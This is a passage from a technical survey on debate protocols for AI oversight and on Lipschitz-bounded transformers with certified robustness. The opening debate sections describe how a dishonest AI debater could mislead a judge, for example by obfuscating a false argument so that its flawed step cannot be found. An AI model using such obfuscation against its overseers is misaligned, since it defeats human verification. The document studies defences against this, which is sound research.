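An honest B catches misstatements of 1/(150K) or more with high probability. By the definition, smaller ones shift the final probability by at most K/(150K), or 1/150. Adding sampling errors gives Theorem 6.2. If M would output yes with probability above 2/3, an honest A wins at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent. If that probability is below 1/3, an honest B keeps A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate widens the gap between A's chances of winning in the two cases.

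The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², because measuring a probability to within 1/K takes about K² samples. With the constants in the written protocol, this is about 20 million times K², which is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with T. The theorem was also checked in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

K depends on how M combines its answers. The table shows three procedures that ask T = 10,000 questions.

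| Procedure | K | K² |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes only if all answers are yes, when each is almost certain to be | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Follow the majority, when each answer is a coin toss | 80 | 6,400 |
| Follow the majority, when each answer is yes with probability 2/3 | about 6 | 36 |

In the first row, lowering every probability from 1 to 0.9999 cuts the chance of a yes from 100% to 37%. In the last row, every probability would have to shift by about 1/6 to overturn the result.

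Every procedure with T steps has a K of at most about T, because if each answer's probability changes by at most δ, two runs of M with the same random numbers receive a different answer somewhere with probability at most Tδ. The theorem's premise therefore always holds, but the result can be worthless. When K is of the order of T, the judge needs on the order of T² answers, while carrying out M takes at most T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. Even the coin-toss majority does not meet this condition.

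### Why a steep transformer does not refute the theorem

Newhouse and colleagues list debate among the uses of Lipschitz certificates for networks, but the constant in Definition 6.1 is a property of M. It concerns changes in the probabilities of human answers, while a transformer's constant concerns changes in embedding vectors, and one can be small while the other is infinite.

The debaters may be transformers with no Lipschitz constant. The theorem places no limit on a dishonest debater, including on its computing time. It does assume that an honest debater can follow the protocol, which includes predicting human judgements accurately. This is a demanding assumption, but smoothness would not make the predictions accurate.

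M could also include a transformer, for example one that reads 20 human answers and writes a conclusion. Each answer is given to it as one of two fixed texts, so the argument about shared random numbers applies and K is at most 20, even if the network's Lipschitz bound is 10²⁶⁴. A small bound in embedding space would help only if it implied that changing one answer hardly changes the conclusion, which is a much more specific claim.

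Replacing the human raters with a transformer is more worrying. If the transformer's answer probabilities are within δ of the human ones on every question, the final probability shifts by less than Kδ, which is 0.06 for K = 6 and δ = 0.01. The theorem does not ensure that δ is small, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is systematically wrong on some questions.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

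Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the whole procedure. A recursive debate is shorter because A only splits the claim into subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and the two continue with that one. But recursive debate has the obfuscated arguments problem, in which A splits a false claim so that one part is wrong and nobody can find it. For instance, A might assert that a large number is prime by claiming that it has no factor in any of several ranges. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but neither may be able to find a range that contains a factor.

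*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task from finding the flaw to assigning probabilities to the subclaims. A must then name a subclaim whose probability B got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, A cannot do this reliably and gains almost nothing.

B could abuse this by giving slightly low probabilities to everything, so an honest A needs an argument that tolerates small errors. The paper calls a step of an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are coordinated. Like K, ρ is a Lipschitz constant of the argument with respect to the subclaims' answers.

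Suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the majority requires flipping a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. Flipping a random quarter of the supporting studies changes the conclusion every time, while each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/4, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, flipping one of the 50 is enough, and ρ is 50. If the claim requires all 99 studies to support it, ρ is 99. A mathematical proof is normally like this last case, since one false step breaks it.

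An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by using each answer's overall probability, as above.

In the corrected theorem, an honest A with a stable argument of depth d earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a suitable B, any A earns at most that amount times its probability of being right, plus a small error η. Only the first bound requires stability, so the protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, but false claims gain no advantage. The reward in the first bound shrinks quickly with depth. For ρ = 4 and d = 5 it is 1/4,096, and η has to be well below that. B's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, which makes a vote over 99 studies infeasible.

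*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the previous one, removes several of these limits. In its protocol, A states an answer for every subclaim. B first checks whether the step is more sensitive than ρ allows. If it is, A loses at once. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities computed from the structure of the argument. In the example with two-thirds support, B picks with equal probability among the studies that A counts as supporting. If the claim is false, A has misreported at least a quarter of those studies, so B picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4.

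A single debate over d levels exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per step and five levels, the full argument has about 9.5 billion endpoints, but if ρ = 4, about 3,100 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 95% probability. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees good results only on average over questions, and its B has to be tailored to A's strategy.

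Li and colleagues also proved that this number of human judgements is close to the minimum. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and its endpoints are all different questions, then B and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d human judgements to verify it. For ρ = 4, five levels and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is about 920. No protocol can avoid this dependence on stability if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

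A similar condition applies without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and instead let a single AI prove its result to a verifier who spot-checks some of the human answers it relied on. This works if the result stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the answers changes. The most efficient version needs on the order of 1/ε checks and assumes that a cheating AI has limited computing power. Some restriction is unavoidable, because earlier work showed that no such proof system exists for all computations. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, such as by taking the majority answer from several people. This protects the result against occasional mistakes, but not against an error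 that most people share.

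## How can a transformer be changed so that a useful bound holds?

A transformer can have a small Lipschitz bound if its attention scores do not grow with the input, no layer divides by a number close to zero, each residual branch adds only a small share of the output, and every weight matrix has a limited norm. Researchers have proposed replacements for every component that violates one of these conditions. A model needs all of the changes because its overall bound is the product of its components' bounds, and one very large factor is enough to make that product useless.

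### Attention based on distances

Dot-product attention is steep when a token splits its attention between tokens that are far apart. Kim and colleagues prevent this by computing the scores from distances. In their L2 attention, the weight of token i on token j is proportional to

exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d),

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ the key of token j and d the dimension of a key. The query and key matrices have to be equal, and each head also multiplies its output by W_Q W_Qᵀ / √d.

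When the two matrices are equal, every token's query coincides with its own key. Its score with itself is therefore always the highest, and its weight on another token falls exponentially with the squared distance. In the example with tokens t, c and −c, dot-product attention had slope 1/3 + 2c²/3 at t = 0. L2 attention has slope

(1 + 4c²e^(−c²)) / (1 + 2e^(−c²)),

which never exceeds 1.65, however large c is.

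If the query and key matrices are unequal, the slope can still grow without limit. For example, with tokens 10, 0 and −20, a query weight of 1 and a key weight of −1, the first token's query is 10 and the keys are −10, 0 and 20. The second and third keys are equally close to that query, so each gets half of the weight, and the slope of the first token's output is −200. Multiplying all the tokens by ten changes the slope to −20,000.

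For L2 attention with equal matrices, Kim and colleagues prove the bound

L ≤ √(n/d) · (4φ⁻¹(n − 1) + 1) · √(Σ ‖W_Q‖² ‖W_V‖²) · ‖W_O‖,

where n is the number of tokens, the sum runs over the heads, W_O combines their outputs, and φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ(x) = x·e^(x+1). The bound holds for inputs of any size but depends on the sequence length. For one head with d = 128 and weight matrices of norm 1, it is 52 for 1,000 tokens and about 1,140 for 131,072. The function φ⁻¹ grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. It appears because many distant tokens can together outweigh a near one. In the maximum norm the factor √n disappears, and only this slow growth remains.

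### Attention with limited scores

When a head's scores change slightly, its output changes by the covariance between the score changes and the values, weighted by attention. The size of this change is at most the largest change in any score times the length of the longest value. In ordinary attention, both factors grow with the input.

In 2021, George Dasoulas, Kevin Scaman and Aladin Virmaux proposed dividing the scores by a number that grows with the sizes of the queries, keys and values. In the three-token example, dividing the scores by c² changes the slope from 1/3 + 2c²/3 to 1 for every c. Brau and colleagues describe rescaling the scores as a smaller change than replacing the dot product.

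Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, limit both factors by rescaling every query, key and value to a length of at most 1. The query becomes

q = xW_Q / √(‖xW_Q‖² + ε),

and keys and values have the same form. The head then computes ν · softmax(τQKᵀ)V, where τ and ν are fixed or learned numbers. The scores are now essentially cosines of angles, multiplied by τ. Qi and colleagues prove the bound

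L ≤ (2ν/√ε) · (n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + n‖W_V‖).

For 100 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and all other quantities equal to 1, this is 6.4 million. Much of that comes from the proof. Applying the covariance argument to the rescaled vectors gives

L ≤ (ν/√ε) · (√n · τ‖W_K‖ + τ‖W_Q‖ + √n · ‖W_V‖),

or about 6,600 in the same case. The remaining factor of 316 is 1/√ε, as in layer normalisation.

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu et al., 2024) keeps the dot product but divides it by d instead of √d. The usual √d suits random vectors, because the dot product of a query and a key has standard deviation √d when their coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. But if the two vectors are identical, their dot product is about d, and a worst-case bound has to cover that case.

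Suppose that attention scores are query-key dot products divided by the dimension d, and that no query, key or value has a root mean square above 1. Measure each change by its largest root mean square at any token. If the queries change by δ, each score changes by at most δ, and so does the output. Changing the keys or the values by δ also changes the output by at most δ. All three depend on the same input, so the total change in the output can reach 3δ, and multiplying the output by 1/3 reduces the Lipschitz bound to 1. If the dot products were divided by √d instead, the total for d = 128 would be 23.6δ rather than 3δ. Under this measure, the bound does not depend on sequence length.

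This result still depends on the size of the inputs. If the root mean squares can reach r, the same argument gives a bound of (1 + 2r²)/3 after the multiplication by 1/3, which is 67 for r = 10.

Limiting the scores also limits how much weight an attention head can put on one token. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no token among 1,000 can receive more than about 0.7% of the weight. Multiplying the scores by 3.5 would allow one token to receive half the weight, and would increase the parts of the bound that involve queries and keys by only the same factor.

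For models with a fixed number of tokens, such as vision transformers, Castin and colleagues suggest keeping ordinary attention and dividing its output by their bound. This makes the layer 1-Lipschitz on bounded inputs, but it can shrink the layer's output to almost zero. With 200 tokens, ‖A‖R² = 100 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, the version of the bound with n + 1 is about 2,500. Vuckovic and colleagues note that the constant can also be controlled through the size of the input region.

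In 2023, Xu, Li and colleagues proposed a self-attention layer whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. They make its linear maps orthogonal, so the maps never lengthen a vector, and then bound the softmax and the weighted average.

### Normalisation

Qi and colleagues replace layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the spread:

CenterNorm(x) = γ · (D/(D − 1)) · (x − mean of x) + β.

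CenterNorm has a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. When γ is 1, its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), where D is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates, that is about 1.0002. Training has to hold γ within a fixed range to keep the constant near this value. CenterNorm doesn't make large tokens smaller, so the next attention layer needs a Lipschitz bound that holds for inputs of any size. Cosine attention can have such a bound, unlike dot-product attention.

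Newhouse and colleagues remove all normalisation and instead keep the tokens small by capping the root mean square of every embedding vector at 1. If no later layer can increase the root mean square, it stays at or below 1 throughout the network.

Large and colleagues retain layer normalisation and count its sensitivity as 1, which is right for a token whose root mean square is about 1 but too low for a token whose root mean square is smaller. They count the sensitivity of ReLU as 1/√2, which fits inputs with balanced signs, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. These typical values are adequate for choosing the size of training steps, as the authors intend, but a certificate has to use the worst case.

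### Residual connections

An ordinary residual connection x + g(x) doubles the bound even when g has a constant L of only 1. Qi and colleagues multiply g by a small learned weight α. Large and colleagues also shrink the direct path and use

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x),

where N is the number of layers. This has a bound of 1 + (L − 1)/N, which is exactly 1 when L = 1. The table compares the bounds after 24 connections.

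| Residual connection | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + g(x) | 17 million | 3 · 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ |
| x + g(x)/24 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 4,300 |
| (23/24)x + g(x)/24 | 1 | 2.7 | 2,100 |

If L stays the same as N grows, the bounds in the second row approach e^L and those in the third approach e^(L−1), so adding layers does not make them grow without limit. Qi and colleagues state their bound for the whole network as e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any residual branch. But their bound for attention can put κ in the millions, and e^κ then has millions of digits. Multiplying the factors directly gives a much smaller bound, but for 25 branches with κ = 6.4 million it is still about 10¹³⁵, which is useless.

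In practice L varies, because the bound for attention depends on how large the tokens can become. In their model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, Newhouse and colleagues allowed weight norms of up to 16, measuring vectors by their root mean square. Two such matrices can enlarge a token up to 227 times in a feed-forward layer and 85 times in attention. With 12 layers of each kind and connection weights of 23/24 and 1/24, the proved limit on token size therefore reaches about 10²⁰, and the bound for attention contains the square of this limit. The weighted connection prevents such growth only if the branches have constants of at most 1 and the tokens stay within unit norm. The largest coordinate that Newhouse and colleagues saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, far below the proved limit.

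Pethick studies models that apply the same block T many times and add the encoded input u again on each pass. He shows that this amounts to the update

z ← βu + (1 − β)T(z), with β = 1/2.

If T has Lipschitz constant L and q = (1 − β)L is below 1, the update is a contraction. A change of length δ in the added input u then moves the final state by at most about βδ/(1 − q), however many times the block runs. With β = 1/2 and L = 1.5, this limit is 2δ. Without the added input, 20 passes through the block could amplify a change about 3,300 times. For β = 1/2, the bound requires a proof that L is below 2.

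### Weight matrices

Even a well-designed architecture loses its bound if the weights grow during training. LipsFormer divides each feed-forward and convolution matrix by its largest singular value before training, but training can change the weights freely. Large and colleagues also don't enforce their limits during training. Newhouse and colleagues apply a limit after every training step and compare several ways of doing so. The table shows the effect on a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.5 when the limit is 1.

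| Method | New singular values | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation: divide by the largest | 1, 0.67, 0.17 | yes |
| Spectral cap: cut off everything above the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 | yes |
| Spectral hammer: reset only the largest | 1, 2, 0.5 | no |
| Orthogonal projection: set all to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes |

Capping changes the matrix less than any other method that meets the limit. Computing all singular values after every step would be slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap. Their "soft cap" applies the polynomial x − αx³ to the weights, then applies x + αx³ to the result. For a matrix, x³ means WWᵀW, which cubes each singular value and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. For small α, the two polynomials together subtract about 3α²x⁵, so a singular value half as large as another shrinks by only about 1/32 as much.

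An orthogonal parameterisation builds the limit into the layer. The program trains an unrestricted square matrix θ and uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weight matrix. As Luo and colleagues explain, W is then orthogonal for every θ. It preserves all lengths, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Another method, Björck orthogonalisation, repeats the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. If all singular values start at or below 1, none ever rises above 1, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. These constructions add computation to every training step, but Brau and colleagues note that the finished model can store the resulting matrix.

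Some layers need more than a limit on the spectral norm. Pethick shows that SwiGLU's Lipschitz constant depends on products of spectral norms and row norms, where the row norm is the length of a matrix's longest row. This norm limits how large a single coordinate can become before SwiGLU multiplies it by another. The earlier bound of about 134, for inputs of length 64 and spectral norms of 1, falls to 67 if no row of the two input matrices is longer than 0.5. Newhouse and colleagues replace SwiGLU with GELU divided by 1.13, whose Lipschitz constant is 1 for inputs of any size.

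### Why the optimiser matters

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. Muon sets all singular values of each update to approximately 1 and multiplies the result by the learning rate η. If the approximation never exceeds 1, the update has a spectral norm of at most η. Weight decay multiplies the old weights by 1 − λη, where λ is the decay strength, so

new norm ≤ (1 − λη) · old norm + η.

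If the old norm is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is too, so weight decay keeps the norm from exceeding 1/λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.1. The soft cap can also enforce a limit, because a Muon step can push a singular value at most η above it, and Newhouse and colleagues prove that some α always brings the value back within the limit.

AdamW, the more common optimiser, rescales each entry of the update separately. If every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 update is either η or −η, its spectral norm can be anything from 64η to 4,096η, depending on the signs. There is therefore no comparably tight limit on the update's norm to use with weight decay, and a soft cap strong enough for the worst case would usually shrink the weights far too much.

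A hard limit is still possible with AdamW, because dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value after each step (spectral normalisation) works with any optimiser, provided the program computes that value accurately. But the division also shrinks every other singular value, and can shrink them severely after a large update. In the experiments by Newhouse and colleagues, both weight decay and spectral normalisation gave a better trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW.

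### What can a Lipschitz transformer represent?

A transformer with a small constant could be useless if the restriction excluded most functions of interest. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that it need not. Their feed-forward layer is

F(x) = x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

The layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth, whereas the general rule for residual connections would give a bound of up to 3. Its Jacobian is I − τWᵀSW, where the diagonal matrix S has a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1.

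The attention layer works the same way. It subtracts η times a weighted average of the vectors Ay from the query token x, where y runs over the context tokens, A is a learned matrix and the weights are proportional to e^(x·Ay). The same matrix produces both the scores and the values. The Jacobian with respect to x is I minus η times the covariance of the vectors Ay. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖², the Jacobian's eigenvalues also lie between −1 and 1. In the three-token case, with the context 0, c and −c, A = 1 and η = 2/c², the slope at x = 0 is −1/3 for every c.

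This constant of 1 holds when only the query token changes and the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance between token distributions, and the network's constant is finite but may be larger than 1. Their theorem covers functions that output a single number, on a bounded set of inputs. If such a function has constant 1 in the query and any constant C in the context, some transformer of this type satisfies the same two bounds and approximates the function to within any desired error everywhere on that set.

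The proof combines simple networks by taking maximums and minimums, which never increase a Lipschitz constant. It first shows that a network can match the target's values at any two inputs, apart from borderline cases. Combining enough of these networks then approximates the target everywhere. The method doesn't extend directly to vector outputs, because vectors have no natural order and so no obvious maximum.

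A classifier with two classes needs only one output. Brau and colleagues point out that this output can be the signed distance to the decision boundary. That score has Lipschitz constant 1, and the certified radius it gives is the true distance to the nearest change of prediction. By the theorem, a Lipschitz transformer can therefore approximate a classifier with perfect certificates as closely as desired for a fixed context.

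The condition on the context is more restrictive for long texts. Moving one of n tokens by a distance of 1 changes the distribution by at most 1/n, so the output can change by at most C/n, which is 0.01 for C = 10 and n = 1,000. A function that depends on one word anywhere in the context, as PARITY depends on every bit, needs a C that grows with the length of the text.

The theorem also gives no limit on the number of layers or coordinates, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. The permitted step η depends on the largest vector that can reach each layer, which Furuya and colleagues say is hard to determine precisely. The matrices before the first layer and after the last one have no norm limit of their own. The proof selects networks whose overall constants are small enough, but a trained network's constant would need to be checked separately.

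## What do Lipschitz-bounded models lose in accuracy and scale?

A GPT-2-sized language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly about half as often as an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The best Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers have a constant of 1 and useful certificates, but they don't use attention and are still much less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks. Much of this accuracy gap comes from the large margins that certificates require, and more training data closes part of it.

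### A language model with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's size to a fixed prediction loss as fast as possible. Their baseline record took three minutes on eight graphics processors. They removed the model's normalisation layers, used the Lipschitz attention and weighted residual connections described above, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. Training the altered model failed without that limit.

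Calculating the Lipschitz bound takes two passes through the network. The first pass tracks the largest root mean square that any token vector can reach, starting from 1 at the embedding. The second multiplies the bounds for the 24 weighted residual connections. Each connection's bound depends on B, the Lipschitz bound for the function inside that connection.

For a feed-forward layer, B is the product of the two weight norms. (The paper divides this product by 1.13 one extra time, which lowers the smallest bound by about 6%.) For attention, B also depends on the largest possible queries, keys and values, which come from the first pass.

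When every weight norm is at most 1, tokens cannot grow and B never exceeds 1, so the bound stays at 1 through all 24 connections. The overall bound of 10 comes mostly from a final step that multiplies the scores by 8. When weight norms can be as large as 8, a feed-forward layer can enlarge a token by a factor of up to 57, which pushes the bound beyond 10¹⁰⁰.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest entry |
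|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.81 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.58 | 103 |
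| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

A model with a loss of 5.05 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 156 tokens, compared with 27 tokens for a loss of 3.28. The model that reached parity also trained on four times as much text as the baseline. When both trained on the same amount of text, the best constrained model was three percentage points less accurate than the baseline, and its bound was already 10¹¹⁰.

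The last column gives the largest number inside each network on a batch of 393,000 tokens. This number is hundreds of times smaller in the constrained models than in the baseline, so they might be able to run in lower-precision number formats.

LipsFormer had a larger bound than the soft-cap model and was less accurate. The comparison is not quite fair, because Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training of vision models. Newhouse and colleagues rebuilt it for text and computed its bound from the weights after training. Their formula requires the number of tokens, but they used the dimension of an attention head, 128, instead. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives a bound of about 10¹⁵¹.

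Even the bound of 10 becomes much weaker when converted to Euclidean distance. It limits the root mean square change in all the scores relative to the root mean square change in one token's coordinates, and there are far more scores than coordinates. If the model has GPT-2's 768 coordinates per token and about 50,000 vocabulary entries, the Euclidean bound for a change to one token is 10 · √(50,000/768), or about 81. A margin of 1 then guarantees an unchanged prediction only for changes of up to about 0.009 to the token's embedding vector, which can have a length of 28.

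On an easier task, a small bound did not hurt performance. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 2 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. With a bound below 2, it predicted 60% of characters correctly and had a loss of 1.29. The published baseline, a larger model trained for more steps, had a loss of 1.47, although its settings may not have been tuned carefully. The best constrained model had a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6. To get these results, Newhouse and colleagues had to give each residual layer half the learning rate of the next one, and they do not know why this was necessary.

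Furuya and colleagues cite these experiments in their 2026 work on what Lipschitz transformers can represent, and note that most research on certified transformers concerns images.

### Shifts instead of attention

The image models with the best certificates replace attention with a fixed shift. *LipNeXt* divides the coordinates of each image patch into five groups. It shifts four groups by one patch, one each to the left, right, up and down, and leaves the fifth in place. Values shifted past an edge wrap round to the opposite side. Each patch therefore receives values from its neighbours, and information can travel 32 patches in 32 layers.

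Attention can amplify a small change in the input because the change can alter where a token reads from. A shift always reads from the same places and only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 for inputs of any size. *LipNeXt* proves that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances when the edges wrap around.

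The other steps in a layer multiply by orthogonal matrices and take the absolute value of some coordinates. None of them can increase the distance between two inputs, and there are no residual additions to raise the bound. The network therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 1 at any depth, and one forward pass gives both the prediction and its certified radius.

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) had earlier adapted ShiftViT, a vision transformer that uses shifts in place of attention. It replaced ShiftViT's normalisation with CenterNorm, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and its GELU activation with one that sorts pairs of coordinates and has Lipschitz constant 1.

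Menon and colleagues train with dropout, which sets a random share p of the activations to zero, and they multiply the Lipschitz bound by 1 − p when they test the model. This step is doubtful because it is valid only if the software also multiplies the activations by 1 − p at test time. Common software instead scales up the remaining activations during training and changes nothing at test time. In that case, the bound is too low and the certified radii are too large.

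BRONet, from Lai, Huang and colleagues' *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, is the strongest convolutional competitor. The next table compares these networks with CertViT, a transformer that keeps a form of attention. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then the certified robust accuracy, also as a percentage, at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), the size of a change of 36 brightness steps in a single colour value. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. None of these networks used generated training images.

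| Network | How patches exchange information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | attention based on distances | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| BRONet | convolutions | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | shifts | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 |

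Shifts are not clearly better than convolutions at similar size. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, which uses shifts, certifies 71.2% of images with 64 million parameters, and BRONet, which uses convolutions, certifies 70.6% with 68 million. LipNeXt's main advantage is that it takes less compute to train, so it can be much larger. One pass through ImageNet on eight GPUs took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

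### Results on ImageNet

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, extended Lipschitz certificates to deeper networks and larger images than earlier work had. They found that fast methods gave loose bounds for ordinary residual blocks, and they designed LiResNet, a network whose blocks are easier to bound. *LipNeXt* compares its results with LiResNet and BRONet. The cells again give ordinary and certified accuracy in percent.

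| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter network is only half a point ahead of a BRONet with less than a twentieth as many parameters, though that BRONet also trained on generated images. At radius 1, the larger network is eight points ahead of LiResNet.

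Ordinary networks classify unaltered photographs far more accurately than Lipschitz-bounded ones. BEiT-Large, the vision transformer that Carlini and colleagues used for randomised smoothing, classifies 88.6% of them correctly. Their smoothed version certified 54.3% at radius 1, more than twice the LipNeXt figure, although its certificates are only probabilistic. Part of the difference may come from BEiT's pre-training, which the Lipschitz-bounded networks did not have.

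### Has anyone certified a transformer with attention?

Brau and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) appears to contradict this, as it reports in its abstract better certified accuracy than the best existing Lipschitz-trained networks.

That comparison, however, covers networks made of convolutional and linear layers. For transformers, the abstract reports only robustness against standard attacks. The certified figures for CertViT in the table above come from Menon and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, CertViT classifies 75.1% of images correctly but certifies fewer than half of those, while BRONet certifies 87% of the images it classifies correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, CertViT certifies almost no images.

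To bound attention in CertViT, Gupta and Verma take a pretrained vision transformer and replace its dot-product attention with the distance-based attention of Kim and colleagues. They then reduce the size of every weight by a fixed amount, which sets many small weights to zero, and adjust each layer to keep its outputs close to the originals. Finally, they fine-tune the whole network.

Luo and colleagues note that the bound for this kind of attention still grows with the number of tokens. For 197 tokens and 12 heads with 64-dimensional keys, the usual ViT-B shape, the bound for one layer is about 82 if all weight matrices have norm 1. Twelve such layers with ordinary residual connections have a bound of (1 + 82)¹², or about 10²³, before counting any feed-forward layer. The weights would have to be much smaller to give a useful certificate. Gupta and Verma acknowledge that attention gives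 transformers an intrinsically high Lipschitz constant.

A complete bound must also cover layer normalisation, whose Lipschitz constant can be in the hundreds. Gupta and Verma leave normalisation out when they describe a transformer as consisting of fully connected, convolutional and attention layers.

CertViT is therefore weak evidence against Brau and colleagues' judgement. LipShiFT and LipNeXt do have certificates at the usual radii, but they get them by removing attention, so whether they count as exceptions depends on how one defines a transformer.

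### Lower sensitivity without a certificate

JaSMin, a less demanding method from Yudin and colleagues, leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss. For each attention head, the penalty is the logarithm of the softmax term p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) at the token where that term is largest. This pushes attention to be either nearly one-hot or widely spread, the two cases in which small changes in the scores have little effect.

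They fine-tuned ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet, and attacked it by changing each colour value by up to 2/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, while PGD is a single attack that follows the gradient of the loss to increase it. In the k = 10 version, the penalty also allows attention to spread evenly over ten or more tokens.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
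|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 27.47% | 2.10% |
| JaSMin | 88.83% | 32.58% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.08% | 30.29% | 2.45% |

The standard penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 points. The k = 10 version did not reduce ordinary accuracy and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about a third of a point. On Imagenette, an easier set of ten ImageNet classes, one setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.86% to 10.62% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.00% to 97.07%.

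The penalty makes the model less sensitive on average but gives no guarantee for any particular image, and a stronger attack could lower these figures further. On a CIFAR-100 image, a change of 2/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of 0.43. The best LipNeXt network is guaranteed to classify 28.3% of images correctly under any change up to almost the same length (108/255, or 0.42). It classifies only 63.6% of unaltered images correctly, 25 percentage points fewer than the model with JaSMin. The LipNeXt network is therefore a much better choice for protection against deliberate attacks, but users who mainly want ordinary accuracy would choose the model with JaSMin.

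### How much of the loss is inherent?

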